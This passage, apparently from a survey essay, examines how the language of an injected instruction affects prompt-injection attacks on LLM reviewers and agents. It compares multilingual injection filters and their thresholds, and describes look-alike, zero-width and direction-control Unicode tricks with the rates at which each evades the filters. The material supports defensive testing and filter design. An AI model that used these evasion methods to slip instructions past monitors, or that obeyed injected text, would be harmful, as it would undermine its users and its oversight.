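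| Instruction in | Average change in score | Decision changed | From accept to any lower decision | From accept to strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 51.9% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 18.4% | 0.0% |

The last two columns apply different definitions of success to the same reviews, and the comparison between languages changes with the definition. English, Japanese and Chinese injections work equally well at making a paper lose its acceptance, but English works more than twice as well as Chinese at producing the harshest verdict.

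The Arabic instruction barely changed the average score. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because developers have concentrated on English. That would support the comprehension argument, but the instruction may also have been damaged before it reached the model. Hidden text can work only if the software that extracts text from the PDF preserves it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested several extraction programs for this before running any attacks. Arabic runs from right to left and its letters change shape within a word, so extraction can scramble it. Theocharopoulos and colleagues do not report checking whether their Arabic text was extracted correctly.

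With the Arabic versions, 37% of the model's decisions changed. Fewer than 20% of all decisions became harsher, so about 17% became milder. The added text is the most likely cause, because the model ran without random sampling and should have given the same paper the same review twice. The text may have disrupted the review without the model following it as an instruction, and it also pushed some of the paper's own text past the 6,000-character limit. Testing a harmless Arabic sentence in the same place would show how many decisions change for those reasons alone.

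The wording of the user's request can also affect the results of such tests. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), hidden prompts had no effect on the review when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Translating the request may also make it slightly more or less specific, which could change the result even if the language itself has no effect on the attack.

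### How translation can create or hide a gap

Small changes in tone can matter more than a change of language. *Hidden in Memory* compared 20 English versions of its attack in five styles. Kimi K2.6 saved the false memory 96% of the time when the request to save it was direct, 57% when the request was conversational and 3% when it was only hinted at. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 98%, 73% and 8%.

The same language could look safe if the translator softens a command into a suggestion, or dangerous if the translator makes it more forceful. Korean has an elaborate system of honorifics, so a translator has to choose a level of politeness that the English original does not specify. Reviewers who check only the meaning of a translation would accept several versions, and an attack might work with only some of them.

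Names cause a more mechanical problem. In the joint tests, the Telugu team wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools so that they would match. Some agents converted the names back into Latin letters before calling a tool, so the tool found no match. The Hindi team saw one agent fail a task this way, while the other kept the Hindi names and succeeded. In a test that counts only completed attacks, the failed search would look like resistance to the attack.

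The same kind of error can make an agent look less safe. Some of the joint tests contained no attack and checked whether the agent handled private information sensibly, and an agent that could not run the tools failed them. In Telugu, technical failures accounted for about 14% of Model A's results on privacy tasks, compared with 1.3% in English.

Adapting a test to local life can also change the task. The Hindi team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money, and some bank account numbers with India's UPI payment system. This makes the scenarios more realistic for Hindi speakers. But if an agent is more cautious with one payment service than another, the difference will look like an effect of Hindi in the results.

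### How graders can create or hide a gap

The institutes had people grade every response, then compared the human grades with the verdicts of two language models. On average, the better model's verdicts differed from the human grades on 15% to 36% of responses, depending on the language, and the other model's on 23% to 41%. Such errors would matter less if they were the same in every language, because they would then largely cancel out in a comparison between languages.

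People and a language model graded the same responses in the Japanese team's comparison, and their grades differed. The table shows the share of injection tasks that the agents passed according to each.

| Agent and grader | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, graded by people | 66% | 58% |
| Model A, graded by a language model | 26% | 29% |
| Model B, graded by people | 8% | 13% |
| Model B, graded by a language model | 13% | 11% |

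For both agents, the automatic judge ranked the two languages in the opposite order from the human graders. These reversals are small and could be chance. The judge's errors on Model A are more serious. They were 40 points in English and 29 in Japanese, far larger than the 8-point gap the human graders found between the two languages.

The two judges were also usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. In Farsi, one of them disagreed with people on only 4% of the injection tasks. The Telugu team describes a fraudulent request that both agents carried out fully in English and in Telugu. One judge correctly marked the English response as unsafe but passed the Telugu one, so the results showed a language gap even though the agents' behaviour was the same.

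A program that checks the agent's actions, as in Agent Security Bench, avoids these problems. If researchers score written answers by exact match, they have to confirm that correct answers match in each language, as the Tamil study did with its harmless prompts. Otherwise, they could count a spelling variant as resistance.

### A test for the language of the instruction

A study could isolate the effect of the injected instruction's language by combining features that already exist in different experiments:

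1. The user's request stays the same throughout. The page and the instruction each appear in English and in the other language, in all four combinations, as in the invented Korean example. This separates the effect of the instruction's language from that of a mismatch with the page.
2. Fluent speakers write several instructions for each action directly in their language, with the same number of attempts to improve them as the English writers get. Many wordings per language keep one lucky or clumsy phrase from deciding the result.
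3. In one control, the user gives the agent the same instruction, which shows whether the agent is able to carry it out. In another, a harmless sentence in the same language takes the instruction's place, which shows how much any added text disturbs the agent.
4. The researchers inspect the text that reaches the model, after the software has extracted it from the page or file.
5. A program checks for the same action in every language. Names, addresses and account numbers have the same form everywhere, so that a mismatch cannot stop the attack.

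The tests should also use attacks that succeed only some of the time in English. Switching to another language can hardly raise a success rate of 99%, as seen with undefended GPT models, or lower a rate of 0%, as seen with Claude Sonnet behind a good defence.

The number of scenarios depends on the size of the gap. For two underlying rates p₁ and p₂, a test that should detect the difference 80% of the time needs roughly this many independent attempts per language:

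n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this calculation, distinguishing 31% from 6%, the rates in the Tamil study, takes about 35 scenarios. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes about 680, far more than the 38 injection tasks in the joint tests. Using the same scenarios in every language can reduce the number needed, because researchers can then compare each scenario with its own translation. Running one scenario many times cannot replace new scenarios, since it mostly measures that scenario more precisely.

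Even a good result would apply only to the system tested. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 saved false memories in 97% of attempts when the system prompt and document format resembled OpenAI's, and in 3% when they resembled Anthropic's. The documents and the attack were the same in both cases. A language gap measured in one product could therefore be smaller or larger in another that uses the same model.

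## Whether the filter or the model is the weak point

Many agents run a filter over the text they fetch. If the filter blocks whatever it flags, an injected instruction works only when the filter misses it and the model then obeys it:

attack success = P(filter misses the instruction) × P(model obeys it, given that the filter missed it)

Suppose the filter misses 10% of English attacks and the model obeys 20% of the ones that get through, so 2% succeed. If 10% of the same attacks succeed in Korean, the filter may be missing 50% of them, or the model may be obeying every one that gets through. A developer can replace a weak filter without changing the agent, but a weak model needs more safety training.

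Attack reports often leave unclear whether the filter or the model failed. For example, either could have failed when a hidden Hebrew command worked on Atlas. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had its filters switched off, so it tested only the models.

The filter may be the weak point because it is usually a much smaller model than the agent. It has to be fast and cheap to run, since it checks everything the agent reads. Comprehension tests by Nawal and colleagues suggest that a small filter may fail to understand, and so miss, an instruction in a low-resource language that the agent can follow easily.

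### How a filter is trained

To train a filter, a developer collects texts, labels each one as an attack or as harmless, and adjusts a classifier until it predicts the labels. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) built a filter for injected instructions in English and Bangla from two classifiers. The larger one is based on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. The classifier outputs the probability that a text contains an attack.

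The smaller classifier counts short sequences of characters and learns which ones are common in attacks. It doesn't use the meaning of the text, and English and Bangla use different scripts, so what it learns from English examples is almost useless in Bangla. A language model can do better, because it may have learned in pre-training that a sentence and its translation mean similar things. The hybrid filter takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities.

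The developer then chooses a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

### Why an English threshold can misfire

A developer might choose a filter's threshold using English text and apply it to every language. That works only if a given score means the same thing in each language. In the invented example below, a filter scores texts from 0 to 100, and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless pages.

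| Language | Threshold | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Harmless pages flagged, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Language B, English threshold | 50 | 55 | 2 |
| Language B, own threshold | 38 | 85 | 10 |
| Language C, English threshold | 50 | 95 | 150 |
| Language C, own threshold | 65 | 70 | 10 |

In language B, all scores are lower than in English, and a lower threshold recovers most of the missed attacks. In language C, the filter gives high scores to much of the text, harmless or not. A study that reported only attacks caught would rank C above English, even though the filter also flags 15% of harmless pages in C. Raising the threshold fixes the false alarms but lets 30 attacks through. The filter needs better training because it separates attacks from harmless text less well in C than in English.

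False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, the filter catches 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 English pages. It also flags 999 harmless pages, so about 92% of its alarms are false. In language C, the English threshold would produce almost 15,000 false alarms on the same number of pages.

Google's filtering service, Model Armor, lets developers choose among three thresholds for raising an alarm. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the risk of false alarms as very low at the highest threshold, moderate at the middle one and high at the lowest. It recommends starting with the highest or middle threshold for prompt injection, and advises developers to test on their own examples of good and bad text. A company that tests only in English would not notice a problem like the one in language C.

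Real filters show the same effect. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) scored prompts by their similarity to known English attacks. To keep false alarms between 1.3% and 1.7% on one set of prompts, they needed a threshold of 0.79 in English, 0.74 to 0.75 in Russian and Chinese, and 0.73 to 0.74 in Arabic. The English threshold would have missed more attacks in the other three languages. On another set, the threshold was 0.60 in English and 0.70 in the others, so the English threshold would have caused more false alarms in those languages. A fixed correction for each language would not have worked on both sets.

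### Languages tested and languages accepted

Most commercial filters accept text in any language, but their makers have tested them in only some. The table covers detection of prompt attacks.

| Product | Languages tested | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | Accepted, but quality may vary |
| Google Model Armor | The same eight and Korean | Accepted, but quality may vary |
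| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | 84 entries, 17 of them also tuned | Ineffective, according to Amazon |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish, all tuned | Ineffective, according to Amazon |

The eight Microsoft languages come from an older version of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, and Microsoft lists the same eight in its current FAQ for its content safety models in general. Prompt Shields has separate checks for attacks typed by the user and for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. Microsoft applies the document check to the results of an agent's tool calls as well as to user input. Microsoft (2025) describes detection as one of several layers, along with measures such as marking untrusted text so that the model can recognize it.

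AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* distinguishes most clearly between "optimized" languages, for which Amazon has tuned and tested the filter, and "supported" languages, for which it has only tested it. The 84 entries count some languages twice, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script. The list for blocking unwanted topics is longer than the list for prompt attacks, so a language can be supported for the first and not the second.

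Amazon's and Google's language lists do not give a detection rate for any language, so they do not show how well a filter works in the languages listed. A maker could test a language, get a poor result and still truthfully call it tested.

A filter can also handle a language by translating it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* mention a translation process for non-English requests, which the company improved in March 2026. Until February 2026, Model Armor compared the language the developer specified with the one it detected, and skipped the check if they differed. It now uses the specified language, but a single specified language is a poor fit for a page that contains a comment in another language.

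Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small open classifier that developers can run themselves to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the 86-million-parameter version as trained on attacks in English and other languages. They tested it on jailbreaks in English and ten other languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili. It caught 52.7% of the jailbreaks, and its published precision implies that it also flagged about 3% of the harmless prompts. These figures combine all 11 languages, and the test did not include injected instructions.

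### Unsafe requests in Southeast Asian languages

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) measured how existing filters perform in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao and Chinese. They translated thousands of English requests with Google Translate. The table shows the percentage that each filter caught. LlamaGuard is Meta's filter for unsafe content, and OpenAI's moderation service does a similar job.

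| Filter | Unsafe requests, English | Unsafe requests, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 8B | 58.78 | 49.63 | 41.02 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.74 | 29.40 | 21.91 |
| LlamaGuard 1B | about 45 | about 45 | about 45 |

Shan and Yang emphasise the fall from 58.78% to 41.02% for LlamaGuard 8B, but that comparison changes the type of attack as well as the language. The rate fell by about 9 points for plain unsafe requests in the other languages. It fell by about another 9 when the requests were also jailbreaks, some of which hid their wording in a cipher or a fictional story. The jailbreaks were also based on a different set of harmful questions. Without a rate for English jailbreaks, the effect of language on jailbreaks is unknown.

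The language gap for plain requests was much larger for OpenAI's service, at about 30 points, and absent for the smaller LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard 8B missed 41% of the unsafe requests even in English, so translation does not explain most of its failures in other languages.

These filters look for harmful content, which an injected instruction may not contain. The results show that a filter trained mostly on English can perform worse in other languages, but they do not measure how well any filter detects injections.

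### A filter and models tested together

For injected instructions, Muhtadi and Tazwar come closest to separating the filter's effect from the model's. They placed instructions at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, code and other texts, and machine-translated both the texts and the instructions into Bangla. They tested seven open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with and without their filter. They used a majority vote of several language models to judge whether each attack had succeeded.

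| | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the filter | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| Attack success with the filter | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Reduction | 9.9 points | 5.8 points |

Without the filter, attacks in Bangla succeeded less often on average than attacks in English, though they succeeded more often against three of the seven models. The filter reduced successful attacks by about 32% in English and 22% in Bangla. In this test, the extra weakness in Bangla was therefore in the filter and not in the models.

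One model, Qwen3.5-9B, accounts for much of the difference between English and Bangla. The filter lowered attack success against it by 30.4 points in English and 12.3 in Bangla. Without that model, the average reductions are 6.4 and 4.8 points. But with the filter, the share of attacked cases in which Qwen3.5-9B both resisted the injected instruction and completed the user's task fell from 19% to 2%, averaged over the two languages.

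When the filter flagged a text, the system added a warning in English and Bangla to the model's instructions but did not block the text. The smaller reduction in Bangla could mean that the filter missed more attacks in that language, as Muhtadi and Tazwar suspect, or that the warning had less effect on the models there. In a separate test without the models, the filter caught 89% of attacks across the two languages. If it did about as well here, most of the attacks that succeeded had already been flagged, and blocking flagged text would have helped far more than improving detection.

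But blocking every text the hybrid filter flagged would also have stopped about 11% of harmless texts, a rate calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The larger classifier alone flagged about 53%, so adding the simple character counts made the filter much more usable.

Text length may have contributed to the gap. The larger classifier processes at most 256 tokens, and Bangla probably needs more tokens than English for the same content. An instruction at the end of a Bangla text is then more likely to fall past the limit. A test that allowed each language enough tokens for the same content would remove this difference.

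Muhtadi and Tazwar also report how similar each filter's results are in English and Bangla, but a filter can perform equally badly in both. One multilingual classifier had almost identical scores in the two languages but flagged about 93% of harmless texts.

### Training the filter on more languages

The most direct remedy is to train the filter on examples in other languages. Jiang and colleagues started with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and had a language model translate them into ten other languages. They translated each result back into English to check its meaning, and kept a jailbreak only if the translation still worked as one. They also trained the filter to represent jailbreaks similarly in every language. The test set contained 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts, each in 11 languages. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and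 recall.

| Training data | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10.6% | about 0.3% |
| All translations, unchecked | 98.5% | about 5% |
| Checked translations | 97.3% | about 0.3% |

After English-only training, the filter caught 35 of 330 jailbreaks, hardly more than the 30 that were in English. Training on unchecked translations eliminated nearly all of the misses, and checking the translations mainly reduced false alarms. The last row shows the best of five training runs. Averaged over all five, the filter caught 96.6% of jailbreaks and flagged about 2% of harmless prompts.

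The 10.6% figure is also at the low end. Five other models that Jiang and colleagues trained only on English caught between 14% and 47% of the jailbreaks. Four of them improved greatly with multilingual training, but the fifth, a Qwen2.5 model, stayed at 35%.

A filter may not need training examples in every language. When Jiang and colleagues left one language out of the training data and tested the filter on it, they still got high detection rates in most cases. The lowest was in Burmese, where the filter caught 25 of 30 jailbreaks.

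Shan and Yang got a similar result with SEALGuard, a filter based on a 7-billion-parameter model built for Southeast Asian languages. Before it was trained as a filter, the model caught only 15.1% of unsafe requests and jailbreaks, so ability in a language is not enough to make a model a good filter in it. After training on 14,800 prompts, it caught 97.2%, with false alarms on about 0.6% of harmless prompts.

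Both tests probably overstate how well the filters work, because the training and test prompts came from the same collections and a real attacker can write something new. In SEALGuard's data, harmless and unsafe prompts also came from different sources, so the filter could have learned to recognise the style of each source as well as the harm.

### Translating before checking

A developer can instead translate the text into English and run an English filter on the translation. The agent can still use the original text, unlike in the *MAPS* translation test, where the agent worked from translated input.

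*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built mainly against jailbreaks. It translates each prompt into English and combines three scores: similarity to known attacks, a trained classifier's output, and the output of a general model that checks whether the text fits the description "harmful". If the scores disagree or the total is close to the threshold, a person decides.

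Hasan and colleagues state that the system supports more than 100 languages, but they tested it in five.

| Language | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% to 99.5% | 0.6% to 1.1% | 42 to 50 ms |
| French | 98.1% to 98.7% | 1.0% to 1.2% | 44 to 49 ms |
| Spanish | 96.2% to 98.2% | 0.9% to 1.4% | 45 to 53 ms |
| Hindi | 96.8% | 2.1% | 48 ms |
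| Arabic | 94.3% to 97.5% | 1.5% to 2.0% | 51 to 56 ms |

The ranges come from pairing the filter with different models. For models tested in both English and another language, the other language took 2 to 6 milliseconds longer and had a slightly lower detection rate. The filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, so it is odd that the English detection rate varies by model. The models may have been tested on different prompts, or the rates may partly reflect how the models responded.

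The test compares Sentra-Guard with no defence, so it does not show how much translation contributed. A fairer test would compute the same three scores on the untranslated text. Alanova and colleagues cite research on toxic comments in which translating the text before classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers, especially in low-resource languages, but they warn that translation can change the meaning of a jailbreak.

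Hasan and colleagues name the same weakness, that translation is least reliable in low-resource languages and in text that mixes languages. These are also the cases where an English filter needs the most help. If the translation softens a command, the filter may miss it while the agent still follows the original. The threshold was fixed on one dataset and may not suit others. The only attack Sentra-Guard missed among 24,145 in its main test used look-alike characters, which need to be cleaned up before translation.

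### Matching by meaning

A third approach avoids both translation and new training. Alanova and colleagues stored 13,811 English attack prompts in what they call a codebook. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings, in any language it knows well, get similar numbers. If *f(x)* is the list for a new prompt and *c* the list for a stored attack, both scaled to length one, the prompt's score is its similarity to the closest attack:

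s(x) = max over c of f(x) · c

The filter blocks the prompt if the score reaches the threshold. To cover a new attack, a developer only has to store another English example.

The table shows how many attacks the filter caught with its main embedding model when Alanova and colleagues limited false alarms to about 1%. The other languages are Russian, Chinese and Arabic, with two translation systems used for each.

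| Test set | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections and jailbreaks, same source as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
| Prompt injections and jailbreaks, another source | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| Varied harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| Varied unsafe content (Aegis 2.0) | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

The first two sets include prompt injections, but as separate prompts, not as sentences inside a document. One planted sentence in a long page might hardly change the numbers for the whole text, so this kind of filter would probably have to check the page in small pieces.

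The type of attack affected detection much more than the language did. The filter caught most of the stock attacks in the second set in all four languages, but almost none of the varied content in the last set. The embedding model also made a difference. On one Chinese translation of the first set, the main model caught 21.6% of the attacks and another model caught 4.8%.

Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, which they chose on English data to keep false alarms near 1%. But in their own results on the first test set, thresholds between 0.656 and 0.670 flagged about a third of harmless prompts translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

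On the first set, the filter removed 96.2% of successful jailbreaks on average, although it caught only about a quarter of attacks at the strict threshold. The published counts imply that only 4 to 14 of 500 translated attacks got past the filter in each language, so this test probably used a much looser threshold, which would also have blocked many ordinary requests.

### False alarms, delay and cost for agents

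| Method | Attacks tested | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard, multilingual training | Unsafe requests and jailbreaks, ten languages | 97.2% | about 0.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, multilingual training | Jailbreaks, 11 languages | 96.6% | about 2% |
| *MIPIAD*, multilingual training | Injected instructions, English and Bangla | 89.2% | about 11% |
| Sentra-Guard, translation | Mainly jailbreaks, five languages | 94.3% to 99.5% | 0.6% to 2.1% |
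| Alanova and colleagues, matching by meaning | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and unsafe content, four languages | 3.3% to 91.9% | about 1% |

The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. But *MIPIAD*, the only filter in the table tested on instructions inside documents, has by far the most false alarms. This may be because it is harder to find one harmful sentence in an otherwise harmless text.

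An agent may also read many documents for one task. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.6% would give about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless documents, while a rate of 11% would give about 70%. Users who work in a language with many false alarms would see their agents stop often, and might switch the filter off.

None of these tests used ordinary foreign-language web pages. Most used translated questions and requests as their harmless text, and *MIPIAD* used translated emails, tables and similar documents. Recipes, manuals and forms contain many instructions to the reader, which a filter could mistake for attacks. Sentra-Guard flagged harmless prompts because they contained technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter". Google Cloud says that in October 2026 it added improved detection to Model Armor specifically for emails, documents and files in Google Workspace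 products, so Google appears to treat documents as a separate problem.

The amount of text a filter can process matters too. Sentra-Guard's classifier uses only the first 64 tokens of the translated text, enough for a short request but not for a web page. Model Armor has accepted up to 65,536 tokens since August 2026.

Small filters add little delay. Jiang and colleagues' filter checked a prompt about every 26 milliseconds on two graphics processors and took 29 minutes to train. Sentra-Guard needed 42 to 56 milliseconds per prompt. Either would take longer on a long page, which it would have to check in many pieces. A version of SEALGuard with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion still caught 96.5% of attacks, so covering more languages does not necessarily require a large filter.

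A developer could also use a large general model as the filter, since such models already handle many languages. Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each prompt as safe or unsafe. GPT-5 caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and Claude caught all of them. But the published precision implies that GPT-5 also flagged about 9% of harmless prompts and Claude about 17%. This method adds a call to a large model for every text the agent reads.

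Cost can also depend on language. Google charges for Model Armor by the token and says a token is about four characters. If the service counts actual tokens instead of applying that ratio, checking the same page costs more in a language that needs more tokens for the same text. Translation adds a step for every page that is not in English, while matching by meaning needs only the embedding model and a search through the stored attacks.

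## Whether look-alike and invisible characters are the same problem

A filter can handle both English and Russian well and still miss an English word in which one letter is Cyrillic. Researchers differ on whether such tricks belong with attacks in other languages. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, lists altered characters and changes of language as separate techniques. It groups both under obfuscation because both exploit a gap between the text a defence can inspect and the text a model can read.

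Foreign-language text and altered characters can both get past a filter, but for different reasons. When the text is a Korean sentence, a Korean reader, the filter and the model all receive the same characters, so the attacker gains only if the filter or the model handles Korean poorly. With look-alike or invisible characters, a person sees one text on the screen while the programs receive another. Training a filter on more languages does not fix this, because the altered text is not normal writing in any language. Fixed rules cannot interpret a Korean sentence, but they can often undo the alteration.

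### One word in four forms

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that almost all websites use, gives each of more than 140,000 characters its own number, and a font supplies the shape. Several different sequences of numbers can therefore look the same, as with the word "scope":

| Form | Characters in the file | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | s, c, o, p, e | scope |
| With a look-alike character | s, c, Cyrillic о, p, e | scope |
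| With an invisible character | s, c, o, invisible character, p, e | scope |
| With direction controls | start right-to-left, e, p, o, c, s, end | scope |

A program that searches for "scope" finds only the first form. A tokeniser will probably split the others into rarer pieces, which may never have appeared in a filter's training data.

Most invisible characters have a legitimate use, such as marking where a line may break. Some are visible in certain programs. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and 130 of them displayed nothing. An attacker can use such characters to break up a visible word, as in the table, or to encode a whole message that a reader never sees.

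Direction controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. When a line mixes them with English, software orders the text by fixed rules, and a writer can add invisible controls where those rules give the wrong result. The same controls can reverse English letters on the screen, so that "epocs" in the file is displayed as "scope".

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that text messages with look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact and looked identical on Android phones and iPhones. *DetectRL-X* (2026) reports that zero-width characters, which are invisible and take up no space, can disrupt text in any language. An attack using these characters needs no foreign language, whereas an attack in Korean depends on how well a system handles Korean.

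### From web addresses to language models

In July 2000, scammers used the address paypaI.com, with a capital "I" in place of the last "l", to collect PayPal passwords. This is the earliest case of the trick that Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues found for *Bad Characters* (2021). Web addresses could later include letters from other scripts, which gave scammers many more look-alikes. Many browsers now display a suspicious address in a code made of basic Latin characters, which makes the substitution obvious. This works for an address, but it would make a whole page of Russian unreadable.

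Attackers also first used invisible characters to get past security checks. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters inside web addresses to evade Microsoft's checks in Office 365. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that replacing letters with similar-looking ones substantially reduced the performance of language-processing models but gave human readers little or no trouble.

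Boucher and colleagues combined these ideas into a general attack on text-processing software, using look-alikes, invisible characters, direction controls and characters that remove their neighbours from the displayed text. One altered character could noticeably worsen a model's results, and three could make most models useless. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none. But invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, perhaps because the tokenisers ignored them.

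*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) applied the method to program code, using direction controls to make the code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer ran something else. An agent that asks for confirmation has a similar weakness if the user approves the text on the screen and the agent acts on different characters underneath.

In most of the 2021 experiments, the attacker only needed to make a program fail, whereas an attacker who injects an instruction also needs the model to still be able to read it.

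### How often filters miss altered text

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six filters, five of them on prompt injections. They altered the characters of 476 injection prompts in 12 ways, including look-alikes, invisible characters and reversed text. Separately, they used eight automated methods that swap or misspell the words that most influence a filter's decision. The table shows the average percentage of altered prompts that each filter labelled harmless.

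| Filter | Altered characters | Altered words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 88.0 | 14.8 |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77.3 | 95.2 |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 72.0 | 62.9 |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70.4 | 2.8 |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20.3 | 67.9 |

A filter's result in one column does not reliably predict its result in the other. Meta's filter missed most prompts with altered characters but hardly any with altered words, while the second version of Protect AI's filter had the opposite weakness. Translation, which Hackett and colleagues did not test, is more like changing words than changing characters because it leaves normal text. The results therefore support treating the two problems separately. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the word-changing methods could use the confidence scores of every filter except Microsoft's.

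The rates also overstate the danger to an agent. A prompt counted as a success if the filter labelled it harmless, whether or not a model would have obeyed it, so prompts that the filter had already missed in their original form count too. Averaged over the filters, look-alikes, zero-width characters and three other mild changes got between 44% and 76% of prompts through.

Detectors of AI-written text have the same weakness, and tests suggest it comes from not cleaning the text first. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 20% of characters with look-alikes lowered one detector's success rate from 100% to 59%. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) added zero-width characters to text written by people, and one detector wrongly labeled 98.5% of it AI-written. A simple cleaning step lowered the error rate to 1.0% and restored 97% of the documents byte for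 byte. The study concludes that such results measure whether anyone cleaned the text rather than how good the detector is.

If that also holds for injection filters, cleaning the text would remove much of the weakness in the left-hand column without any new training. Running the same prompts through the filters after a cleaning step would show whether it does. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for instructions planted in web content, offers some support. Its cleaning step mainly reduced attacks that used zero-width characters and added less than 0.5% to the processing time.

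### Whether models follow text that people cannot see

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow messages made entirely of invisible characters. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer, and a model counted as complying if it gave only the hidden answer. The test covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and two ways of encoding the message. In some conditions, the system prompt mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them.

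| Condition | Compliance, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No tools, no hint | 0% to 1.1% |
| Tool for running code, no hint | 0% to 11% |
| No tools, all conditions with hidden text | 0.1% to 16.9% |
| Tool for running code, all conditions with hidden text | 1.6% to 71.2% |

The high rates come from the conditions with hints, where some combinations reached 98% to 100%. Someone who controls only a web page cannot write the agent's system prompt, so the first two rows are closer to an ordinary indirect prompt injection. Graves reads the other rows as a measure of what models can decode when told to. Models with a code tool, which many agents have, often wrote a small program to do the decoding.

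Unicode contains a little-used set of "tag" characters that duplicate the basic Latin letters but are invisible in almost every font. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) reports that, since 2024, security researchers have documented several leading models reading these characters as ordinary text and obeying instructions written in them. But Graves's low rates without hints suggest that this happens unreliably, at least in the models he tested.

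Once a model has decoded a hidden message, the wording affects whether it complies. Phrasing the instruction more bluntly, like a typical attack, lowered compliance in two of the models and raised it in another. Safety training can therefore still affect the outcome after decoding, and any weakness it has in other languages would remain.

### What Unicode normalisation changes

The usual first step in cleaning text is Unicode normalisation, which makes equivalent encodings of the same text identical. The letter "é", for example, can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. A common form, NFC, turns both into the single character. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants, such as the wide Latin letters in some East Asian text, with plain letters.

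Neither form turns Cyrillic "а" into Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters from different alphabets, however similar they look. Cyrillic "р", for example, looks like a Latin "p" but stands for an "r" sound. If normalisation merged letters by shape, it would corrupt every Russian text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that therefore replaces look-alikes using a separate table before normalising.

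Normalisation does not delete zero-width characters either. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* says NFKC removes both these and common look-alikes, but its cleaning step must have done more than NFKC to reduce zero-width attacks.

### How Standard 39 compares strings

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Technical Standard 39, defines a way to test whether two strings look alike. A program computes a "skeleton" for each string:

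1. Arrange the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen, following any direction controls.
2. Separate letters from their accents.
3. Delete characters that normally display nothing.
4. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group.
5. Separate letters from accents again, in case the replacements introduced new ones.

Two strings X and Y are confusable if their skeletons match:

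skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

All four forms of "scope" in the earlier table have the same skeleton. So does "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic letters only.

A second test looks for mixed scripts and needs no other string for comparison. Each character has a set of scripts in which people use it, and the program takes the scripts that all the characters share:

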